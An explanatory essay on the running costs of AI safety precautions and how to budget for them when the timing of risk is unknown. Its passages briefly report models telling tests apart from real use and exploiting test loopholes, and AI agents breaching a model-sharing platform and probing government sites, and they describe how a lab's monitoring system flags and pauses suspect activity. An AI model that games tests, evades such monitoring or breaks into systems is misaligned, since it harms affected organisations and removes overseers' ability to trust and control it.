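# Sustaining costly safety measures when the timing of the risk is uncertain

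## Why are precautions hard to sustain when nobody knows when the danger will come?

AI safety precautions are measures that developers and governments take to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, or to limit the harm if it happens. They include software that monitors what an AI system does, security around the files that hold a model, teams who look for dangerous behaviour, and promises to halt development under certain conditions. Most of them work only while somebody keeps them going. A company that installs monitoring in January has to pay for the computers and staff behind it every month it stays in place, whether or not the danger appears. This recurring expense is the precaution's running cost.

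Precautions have a certain, regular cost, but they bring a benefit only if the danger comes, and nobody knows whether that will be next month, in ten years or never. The people paying for them also get little feedback, because a precaution that works looks the same as one that nobody needed. If a laboratory monitors its models for three years and no disaster follows, the monitoring may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

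Public health officials know this problem well. "When it works, nothing happens," Sommer wrote in *Public Health's Paradox*, an essay from the Johns Hopkins school of public health. But officials can show what life looks like without their programmes, because cholera and polio once devastated whole populations and in some places still do. Anyone defending an AI safety budget has no such example, because the worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened.

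### Readiness, hazard rates and the problem of a clean record

A fire brigade is a familiar example of paying for something one hopes not to use. In *Economic and social cost of fire*, Pickering, Beall and Phillips (2023) estimated for the British Home Office what fire cost England in the year to March 2020. Fire and rescue services spent about £1.4 billion on prevention, training and readiness, roughly 19 times the £74 million they spent on responding to fires. Pickering and colleagues exclude the £1.4 billion from their estimate of the cost of one more fire, because some protection would probably remain desirable even if fires became extremely rare.

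The fire brigade still has an easier task than an AI laboratory, because frequent fires give it plenty of practice and data and let it find faults such as leaking hoses. The figures imply that English crews attended roughly 150,000 fires that year.

Engineers describe how close a danger is with the hazard rate, which is the chance that the harmful event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute NIST, compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at this instant and may change at the next. For pumps or memory chips, engineers estimate the rate by counting how many of the units that still worked at the start of a month failed during it. There is no such population of AI catastrophes to count, so any hazard rate someone quotes for one is a judgement.

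A clean record reveals less about safety than one might expect. NIST explains that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures engineers have seen, and hardly at all on how many units they tested or for how long. A test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of a thousand fail. NIST calls this a paradox, because the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the data that would prove it. Similarly, if a laboratory has never had a disaster, no one can tell from its record alone whether it is very safe or has only been lucky so far.

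Engineers deal with this by making failures happen. They test a product at much higher stress than it would meet in normal use, then work out what the results imply for ordinary conditions. In AI the nearest equivalent is a red team, a group of people who deliberately look for weaknesses, dangerous behaviour and ways to misuse a system. A standing red team does this permanently, on its own organisation's systems. But test results are a less reliable guide to ordinary use for AI than for pumps, which do not behave differently because they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that grew out of an intergovernmental summit in 2023, found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

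A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run, test and monitor models. It matters to safety budgets because product teams, researchers and safety staff all want the same chips, and time used for monitoring can't be used to train the next model.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it says it will use at each level of model capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the companies generally intend to test their models during training, before release and after release, and to revise their policies from time to time. Following a framework therefore keeps costing money,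 even in a year when no model comes near a dangerous level.

A trigger is the observation that obliges a company to act under such a rule. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework. Such uncertainty is typical, so somebody has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether a model has met the threshold.

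### Overhead, reserves and delay

Precautions differ in how they cost, and this affects when they come under pressure.

Overhead is the cost that precautions such as monitoring, security and filters that block dangerous requests add to daily work. It grows roughly in proportion to the work they cover. In August 2026, weeks after a breach involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced closer monitoring of its riskiest training and testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it monitors, not to the company's whole compute budget, and OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it. Building the system was a further expense. OpenAI said that the changes had taken "substantial engineering work" and that it had "incurred great cost",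 according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Governments create overhead mainly through rules that other people pay to follow. Pickering and colleagues put the yearly cost of fire protection in England at £4.6 billion for buildings and £2.0 billion for consumer goods. They add £336 million for workplace fire training, assuming that each of 27.7 million workers spends 45 minutes a year on it. These estimates are rough. The consumer goods figure assumes that fire safety makes up 1.4% of production costs, and other plausible assumptions give figures from £1.4 billion to £3.5 billion. Few people see this money as a separate item, because it is included in the price of a sofa or an office block. A laboratory's monitoring bill is much easier to find and therefore to question.

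A reserve is capacity that an organisation holds ready, such as trained staff, stockpiles or spare machines. It costs about the same whether anyone uses it or not. In government, one example is England's fire service, whose readiness costs £1.4 billion. An AI laboratory may hold reserved safety compute, which is set aside for safety work and unavailable for products or capability research. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling very capable AI. A reserve is hard to keep because it looks idle and others in the organisation may want to use it now. This pressure is stronger for AI chips than for fire engines, because every other team at a laboratory could use the chips at any hour.

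Delaying work as a safety measure postpones revenue, makes people wait longer for useful products, and may let a competitor gain ground. The best-known form of delay in AI is the conditional pause, a promise to stop or delay training or release if a stated trigger is met. One example of delay by an AI laboratory is OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in August 2026, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts as the first of two within three months. In biology, the United States government stopped new federal funding in October 2014 for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the stop in December 2017 after setting up a new review process.

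A conditional pause costs almost nothing until it is triggered, and then its full cost comes at once. Overhead and reserves come up for discussion at every budget round, whether or not anything has happened, and can be cut a little each time. A promise to pause can look sturdy because it may go untouched for years, but it is only really tested when keeping it is most expensive.

### Three kinds of uncertainty about timing

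"Nobody knows when" can mean quite different things, and the right budget depends on which of them is true.

Some hazards are equally likely every year. Hydrologists speak of a "100-year flood", a name that misleads people into expecting one flood per century. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a public explainer from the US Geological Survey, explains that each year begins with the same 1% chance. Two such floods can come in consecutive years, and thirty dry years make the next flood neither overdue nor less likely. Protection against a hazard like this needs a steady budget with no end date. Cutting the budget after a quiet spell is a mistake, because the risk next year is the same. Good reasons to change it would be a cheaper way to get the same protection or a better estimate of the risk. Hydrologists revise their estimates using the highest flow recorded at a river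 gauge each year, and they are least certain where the record is short.

Other hazards grow over time. Mechanical parts fail more often as they wear out, and NIST's handbook shows the failure rate climbing at the end of a product's life. The hazard from AI grows with capability instead of age. A more capable model might be able to break into a company using software flaws that its predecessor could not find. The safety budget should therefore start small and rise with each step in capability. It should also stay somewhat ahead of capability, because a company cannot hire a security team or build a monitoring system within a week of needing one. A lack of past incidents is a poor guide to future risk because that record comes entirely from weaker models.

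Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could no longer rule out the possibility that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The developers had not shown that the danger was real, but they treated their inability to rule it out as enough reason to spend more.

Planning such a budget by calendar year is close to impossible. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems speed up AI research. A five-year plan written for one of these paths would be badly wrong on the others. Tying the money to measured capability makes more sense, just as safety frameworks are meant to tie safeguards to it.

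Finally, the hazard may never come. The danger may rest on a mistaken theory, or some other development may remove it before it matters. Bengio and colleagues separate AI risks with documented harms from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe, and some of the uncertain risks may turn out not to be real. This is a reason to spend in stages. An organisation would keep a modest precaution in place, spend part of the money finding out whether the danger is real, and write down in advance what evidence would lead it to expand or end the precaution.

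Quiet years carry no information about the flood, because the hydrologist already has a good estimate of its chance. But when it is uncertain whether a danger exists at all, each quiet year makes its existence a little less likely, provided the danger had a real opportunity to occur. Five quiet years with models too weak to do the harm are almost no evidence about a model that is strong enough.

Many disagreements about safety budgets arise from different beliefs about when the danger will come. A finance director who suspects that the danger is imaginary sees three calm years as a reason to cut, while a safety researcher who thinks that the danger grows with capability sees no evidence either way. Both are reasoning sensibly given their beliefs about the timing, so repeating the record to each other will not help. They would do better to argue about whether the models of those three years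 could have caused the harm.

Frontier AI poses a mix of risks. Criminals already use AI for scams and cyberattacks, so defences against those need permanent funding like any other policing. How much AI can help with biological weapons depends heavily on how capable the models are. Experts have long disagreed about whether AI systems could escape human control altogether, and for that risk, funding research into the question matters most. A single budget line called "safety" covers all of these, so it is hard to see which spending should change after a year without incidents.

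### Stopping too early and paying too long

Anyone who maintains a precaution can stop too early or continue too long. If they stop too early, they are unprotected when the danger arrives. They then suffer the harm itself and must also spend money and time rebuilding the precaution. Specialists who left for other jobs may not come back, and the organisation remains exposed while it looks for new ones.

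The opposite error is to keep up a precaution against a danger that has passed or never existed. This uses money and compute that could have gone elsewhere. Patients may wait longer for a medical tool, and safety staff may spend years guarding against the wrong problem while a more likely one gets no attention. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar bind for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Their dilemma is about when to start a measure, but an organisation already running one faces it again at every budget round.

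Officials in the United States chose the 1% flood as the standard for flood policy because, according to USGS, they thought it a fair balance between protecting the public and overly stringent regulation. A stricter standard would have protected more homes but burdened more landowners. In choosing this one, officials openly accepted that some floods would exceed it.

Paying for a precaution for too long is easier to notice than stopping too early. The expense appears in the accounts every month, under the name of whoever approved it, while the mistake of stopping too early becomes visible only if the disaster comes, perhaps years later and under different management. A manager who wants to avoid blame this year will therefore worry too much about paying for too long. Results are also a poor guide to whether a decision was sound. After ten years without a flood, a homeowner who cancelled their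 flood insurance may still have made a bad bet, and a neighbour who kept paying did not waste the money.

Whether it is worse to pay for a precaution too long or to stop too soon depends on the danger. Where the harm would be enormous and irreversible, there is a good case for leaning towards paying too long, since wasted money can usually be recovered. But people can describe any number of terrible, unproven dangers, and a laboratory that paid in full to guard against all of them would have no money left to guard against the most likely ones.

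## What do these precautions cost to keep running?

Cost figures for AI safety precautions are scarce and hard to interpret. Companies tend to give percentages without the totals needed to convert them to dollars. Governments publish whole budgets, which show how much they have chosen to spend, but this may be far from what the precautions require.

### Monitoring

The clearest figure from a leading laboratory comes from OpenAI, which reported in August 2026 that monitoring added an overhead of about 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting the model. Training by reinforcement learning involves both. The model makes many attempts at a task, and software then adjusts it according to how well they went. If the 20% applies only to the attempts, monitoring adds less than 20% to the compute used in a whole training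 run.

OpenAI requires the system for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model can use tools (other software that the model operates itself). The rule applies to models at least as capable as one named Sol. Since 7 August it has also applied whenever anyone runs Astra with tools. It does not cover customers' everyday use of older models. The figure is also unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of its compute to safety research.

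Simple detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. A task that sets off many false alarms therefore takes more compute to monitor, which is probably one reason OpenAI found that the overhead varied widely.

Some of the expense is staff time. When the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Somebody has to be on call at all hours, and a false alarm can interrupt an expensive training run. Measuring the expense as a percentage of compute leaves out both the on-call staffing and the interruptions.

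### Misuse filters

The AI company Anthropic has published figures for two generations of the filters that guard its Claude models, which show how far a running cost can fall. The filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, block dangerous content in requests and answers, such as help with making chemical weapons. They use compute because another model has to read the conversation, and they make the product less useful whenever they block a legitimate request.

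In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that the filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. On real customer traffic, the share of requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points. Some of those extra refusals may have been correct, so the number of legitimate requests lost was probably lower.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the refusal rate to 5 in 10,000. Their first change replaced the separate filters for requests and answers with a single filter that read each answer together with its request, which cost about 50% more.

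They then added a smaller, cheaper filter that checked all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a better one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The largest saving came from adding probes, which are very simple detectors that reuse calculations the guarded model already makes. The final system cost less than a fortieth as much as the single filter.

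Combining figures from the two papers gives an overhead of about 0.9% for the final system (23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40). This estimate is rough because the filters in the two papers protected different models.

The papers also differ on whether the original overhead was acceptable. Sharma and colleagues presented an overhead of 23.7% as compatible with practical use. Cunningham and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, wrote that the first system's added compute and refusals had "limited the deployment viability". A company may thus call a precaution's overhead reasonable when introducing it and find the same overhead burdensome a year later.

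The cost of OpenAI's monitoring may not fall as much as Anthropic's costs did, because OpenAI already uses detectors that read the model's internal activity as its first step, which is the change that saved Anthropic the most. Monitoring is also harder than filtering, because it requires judging whether a long series of actions amounts to a break-in rather than detecting a limited range of subjects.

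Testing the filters also takes labour. Sharma and colleagues estimate that outside testers spent about 4,720 hours trying to defeat an early version of the filters, for rewards of up to $15,000. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final 2026 system. A company has to repeat some of this work each time it redesigns its filters.

### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's filters or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND warned that if AI systems improved quickly, protecting their weights would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make, and that the spending had to start immediately.

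Good public figures for this spending are not available. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety framework, it wrote that it had introduced its current level of safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no sum, and it warned that higher levels might not be affordable, or even possible, for one company alone.

One example is RAND's highest standard, Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND judged in 2024 that this level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach it, and taxpayers would presumably pay part of the cost.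 Any estimate of the yearly cost is speculative until somebody has built such a system.

Strong security also makes work slower and less convenient. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data center design for running models, which engineers could build now with proven technology. The design limits connections to the outside world, restricts physical access, and prevents operators from freely changing the software. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. At a laboratory whose engineers change their software every day, the lost work could cost more than the equipment.

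OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in August 2026, when it began requiring stronger isolation for any system running model-written code and even stricter rules for work on Astra. When OpenAI described the changes, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to the new systems. Safety research also had to move, although OpenAI gave it priority. A budget that listed only guards, hardware and security staff would leave out these delays.

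Delaying security measures may also make them more expensive. The think tank IAPS argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that security features are simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is first built, and that some are impossible to add later. It warns that the centres now under construction are not on course to withstand advanced attacks by states.

### Government institutes

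Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models and researches their risks. DSIT (2025), the government department responsible for it, allotted £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. With inflation at 2% a year, however, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about as much as £56.5 million in 2026/27.

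The plan lasted less than a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. If the government spreads this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the budget will rise to £100 million a year.

The institute, known as AISI, reports more than 100 technical staff, so its basic budget comes to at most £600,000 (roughly $800,000) for each of them. This is much more than a salary because the budget also covers policy and operations staff and other expenses.

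Cash budgets can also leave out resources that companies donate. The Treasury's October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government recently changed the center's name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

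Other sources give somewhat different amounts, probably because they count different things. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's funding at $11 million and reports the administration's request to raise it to $28 million in the financial year that began in October 2026. The same request would cut funding for NIST, the centre's parent agency, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that Congress had chosen. In November, ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million.

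Even $28 million would be well below what some outsiders think the centre needs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's current budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the government's AI Action Plan assigns it. Jay Obernolte, a member of Congress who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

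Gates and Szakal give no headcount for the centre. ABC News describes it as tiny and reports that staff have left and that it has no permanent leader. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. Three departures can remove much of the experience that a small organisation's budget pays for.

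### Pricing a week of delay

Nobody sends an invoice for a delay. To price one, an analyst has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a company, the calculation is roughly:

cost of a week's delay = idle capacity + postponed or lost profit + lost customers − savings

Idle capacity means chips and staff with nothing useful to do. A laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on compute spends about $192 million a week. If a pause leaves a tenth of its chips idle, it wastes about $19 million a week, or almost nothing if the laboratory can move those chips to other useful work.

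Lost profit is harder to estimate. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week for 50 weeks before a successor replaces it. If a safety delay pushes both models back by a week, the company still earns the full $5 billion, but a week later. At a return of 10% a year, that wait costs about $10 million. But if the successor arrives on its original date, the first model has one week less on the market, and the company loses $100 million. If a competitor also uses that week to take 5% of the customers for the rest of the model's life, the company loses about another $250 million.

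The same week of delay can therefore cost $10 million or $350 million, not counting idle chips. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the next model and competitors, and the company itself can only guess at these. It also cannot multiply one week's cost by the length of a pause, because slack in the release schedule may absorb a short delay, while a long one may cause the company to miss most of a model's useful life.

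It is easy to overlook the time a pause can save later. During its two-week halt after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI strengthened and tested its research systems. It would probably have had to do some of that work later anyway, so counting the full two weeks as lost time would overstate the delay.

Governments should count the costs of precautions differently from companies. If a customer moves from one laboratory to another, the first loses revenue, but the public may be no worse off. The public does lose when people have to wait for a useful product, and that loss can exceed the company's lost profit because many customers would have paid more than the asking price. So a company's estimate may be much too high or much too low to guide policy.

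### An invented annual bill

The following example combines the main running costs for an invented laboratory. The laboratory spends $10 billion a year on compute, monitors a quarter of it, reserves 5% for safety research and employs 200 safety staff at $1 million each, including pay, benefits and support. All the spending is invented too, although the 20% matches OpenAI's estimate.

| Precaution | Calculation | Yearly cost |
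|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% of $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Reserved safety compute | 5% of $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Safety staff | 200 × $1 million | $0.2 billion |
| Total | | $1.2 billion |

The precautions cost $100 million a month. Compute accounts for five-sixths of this, so the cost rises as the laboratory grows, even if the safety team stays the same size. If the laboratory's compute spending doubled and the same percentages of it went to precautions, the total would rise from $1.2 billion a year to $2.2 billion, with no new precautions or staff.

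The share of its work that the laboratory monitors matters just as much. Extending the monitoring to all $10 billion of compute would raise its cost to $2 billion and the total to $2.7 billion. Halving the overhead would save $250 million a year, more than the cost of the entire safety staff, so engineers who make monitoring cheaper could save the laboratory many times what it spends on them.

The bill leaves out misuse filters, whose cost depends heavily on their design. If half the laboratory's compute serves customers and filters cover all of that half, the overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 would add almost $1.2 billion a year, doubling the bill. At the 2026 overhead of roughly 0.9%, the filters would add about $45 million a year.

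The costs of security and delay are missing too. Based on the earlier figures, a two-week pause could add between $20 million and $700 million, plus the cost of any idle chips.

Outsiders cannot calculate the same costs for a real laboratory. OpenAI has published a percentage for monitoring, but not the amount of compute it applies to, and it has not said how much its two-week halt cost. The leading laboratories do not publish itemised spending on safety staff, reserved compute and protecting weights. If one of them announced that its safety spending had halved, an outsider could not tell whether it had cut its precautions or found a cheaper way to run them.

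## How much is worth spending each year when the date is unknown?

Deciding whether protection against a disaster is worth buying this year doesn't require knowing when the disaster will come. A laboratory facing the hypothetical bill of $1.2 billion a year needs estimates of the chance of the disaster in the coming year, the damage it would do, and the share of the risk that the precautions remove.

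### The break-even rule

Let h be the hazard rate for the coming year as it would stand without the precautions. If the disaster would cause a loss of L dollars, the expected loss for the year is h × L. Precautions that remove a share e of the risk save e × h × L on average. If they cost c a year, they are worth keeping as long as

c < e × h × L

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even hazard rate, c ÷ (e × L). The precautions are worth their cost only when the hazard rate is above this level.

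Suppose the $1.2 billion removes 10% of the risk of a disaster that would cost $500 billion. People in the industry talk about losses of this size. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". He was imagining agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face breach but were more capable. The precautions break even at a hazard rate of 1.2 ÷ (0.1 × 500), or 2.4% a year. At 5%, they save $2.5 billion a year on average, about twice what they cost. At 1%, they save only $0.5 billion.

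That calculation counts everybody's losses, but a company would bear only some of them. Its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, and much of the damage would fall on hospitals, banks and other businesses that never dealt with it. If the company's own share is $50 billion, its break-even rate is 24%. At any hazard rate between 2.4% and 24%, the public gains from the precautions while the company loses money on them. At 5%, for example, the company pays $1.2 billion to save itself an expected $250 million. Its finance director could correctly calculate that cutting the precautions saves the company money, even though the cut would leave the public worse off.

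The break-even rate also moves a great deal with the other estimates. The table keeps the cost at $1.2 billion a year.

| Share of risk removed | Loss of $50 billion | Loss of $500 billion | Loss of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| 10% | 24% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| 20% | 12% | 1.2% | 0.12% |

The share of risk removed is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A company can test how many attacks its filters stop, but it has no way to count the unprecedented disasters its monitoring would stop.

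A set of precautions can also pass the test as a whole while part of it fails. Suppose half of the $1.2 billion removes 8% of the risk and the other half only 2%. The effective half breaks even at a hazard rate of 1.5% and the weak half at 6%. If the true rate is 3%, the laboratory should drop the weak half, even though the full package breaks even at 2.4%. Where costs can be separated, it is better to apply the rule to each precaution individually.

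The rule counts a dollar lost in a disaster the same as a dollar spent on prevention. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance even though premiums exceed the average payout. For a loss large enough to wreck a company or an economy, the break-even rate should be somewhat lower than the formula gives.

### Learning from quiet years

How far a year without a disaster should lower the estimated hazard rate depends on what one believed about the rate to begin with.

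Take a hazard that stays the same from year to year but whose rate is unknown. A statistician might describe the uncertainty with a Gamma(1, 20) distribution. This gives an average rate of 1/20, or 5% a year, and treats low rates as more likely than high ones. It carries about as much weight as 20 years of observation with one disaster in them. If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing t quiet years in a row is e^(−λt), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the share of risk removed. Quiet years are therefore more likely when λ is small, and each one shifts belief towards the lower rates. After t of them the distribution becomes Gamma(1, 20 + t), and the expected rate is

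1 ÷ (20 + t)

The estimate falls from 5% to 4% after five quiet years and to 3.3% after ten. The laboratory should stop paying only when the estimate drops below the 2.4% break-even rate, which happens after about 22 quiet years.

The estimate falls slowly because years without a disaster are unsurprising even when the danger is real. Averaged over all the rates in the distribution, the chance of getting through 22 years without a disaster is 20 ÷ 42, or nearly half. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that Sozou derived the same kind of formula for rewards that may be lost at an unknown rate, such as an animal's stored food.

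The 22-year figure depends on how confident the laboratory was in its first estimate. Someone who also starts at 5%, but with half as much confidence (a Gamma(0.5, 10) distribution), would stop after about 11 years, while someone with twice as much confidence would stop after about 43. So two people who start with the same estimate and see the same evidence can choose stopping dates decades apart.

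Forecasters have used similar mathematics to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, might arrive. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* describes a model by Tom Davidson that treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found severe problems with Laplace's rule, the simplest textbook formula for such cases. The rule gives the chance of success after n failures as 1 ÷ (n + 2), which starts at 50% and is still 20% after three failed years. Davidson's replacement requires the forecaster to state a probability for the first trial and a date to start counting from. Likewise, for a safety budget, t should count only the years in which models could have done the harm.

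If the hazard grows with capability, the advice is almost the opposite. Suppose the rate starts at 0.3% and doubles every year. It is 0.6% in the second year, 1.2% in the third and 2.4% in the fourth, so the laboratory should start paying after three years. Three years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the danger is imaginary, because the chance of that is 0.997 × 0.994 × 0.988, or about 98%, if the danger is real and 100% if it is not. Someone who began with even odds that the danger was real should still put the probability at 49.5% when the precautions become worth buying.

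A company that counts only its own $50 billion would wait much longer, until the hazard rate first exceeds 24% in the eighth year. By then there is about a one in three chance that the disaster has happened.

If the potential damage grows along with its probability, precautions become worth their cost sooner. Amodei expects the scale of possible damage to keep increasing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards. If the potential loss doubled every year along with the hazard rate, the precautions would be worth their cost after a year and a half instead of three years.

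### Spreading a fixed budget over unknown dates

The break-even rule compares costs and benefits within one year. A foundation or research programme with a fixed sum also has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save, and the danger may arrive before the savings can help.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations for when to work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. One reason he gave to delay was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like, so early work may address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

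Other work, such as correcting a field's direction, training people and recruiting others, helps more the earlier it happens, because the benefits accumulate. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also needs an early start because its steps have to happen in sequence, though he was least sure how many years of lead time this required. He concluded that general preparation should come first and most of the specific technical research later. That advice assumed there was plenty of time, based on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

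In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Early arrival looked less likely, but fewer people would have had time to prepare for it, so each additional person could make more difference.

To put numbers on this, he assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Doubling the effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the field is large or small, and one more researcher is worth ten times as much in a field a tenth of the size. The relative value of work on early arrival is therefore

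(relative likelihood) × (relative usefulness of work done now) × (total effort on late arrival ÷ total effort on early arrival)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at his institute in Oxford. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so preparing for early arrival came out about three times as valuable as preparing for late arrival. But when he assumed instead that work done now attracts more work later, preparing for late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

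The estimates varied so much that the medians deserve little trust. Multiplying the lowest answer to each question together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. A more modest conclusion still holds, which is that the low probability of a danger coming soon is not enough reason to leave early arrival out of the budget.

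*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a far more detailed model. In the model, a single funder controls all philanthropic money for AI safety and each year divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return. Research and influence both lose value over time, and each extra dollar spent in a given year buys less than the one before. As preparation increases, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. A computer searches for the spending plan with the best overall chance of success across all possible AGI arrival dates.

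The table shows the average share of the fund that the plan spends each year from 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels correspond to 25%, 10% and 4% chances of success if AGI arrived immediately.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than about 3% a year. Spending is higher than that in all their best plans, and much higher in most. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if AGI is decades away. The reason for slower spending is probably that a funder on the flat beginning of the S-curve does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

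The best rate also rises if other catastrophes might make the work useless, if the funder has more money, or if returns to spending diminish more slowly. It falls if the fund grows more slowly. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best rate was only 4% to 6% a year if fixed, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards if it can change. These rates are still above what funders were spending, but far below 35%.

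The estimate of available money soon became outdated because it included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of publication. The model also excludes safety research that others pay for, so its funder doesn't have to predict what governments and laboratories will do. A real foundation might save its money if it expected them to pay for the same work next year.

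*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also weighs investment returns against the danger of being late, but in its model the best plan spends nothing on research at first if AGI is very unlikely within the decade. Few forecasters would now accept that premise. Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), giving a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He advised governments to prepare more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, while still funding projects that take years to pay off. He put the chance of such AI within five years at only about one in five, so a five-year project would keep roughly 80% of its expected value.

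Ord also warned that officials who hear that many dates are credible may plan for the one they like best. He compared such officials to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

All of this applies better to research than to a laboratory's daily precautions. A foundation can save this year's research money and spend it in 2030, but a laboratory that skips monitoring in March cannot make up for it by monitoring twice as much in June, because any breach in March will already have happened. The yearly break-even test is the better guide for monitoring and security.

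### An estimate for a whole country

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates what a society should be willing to pay. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American government agencies use as the value of one life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

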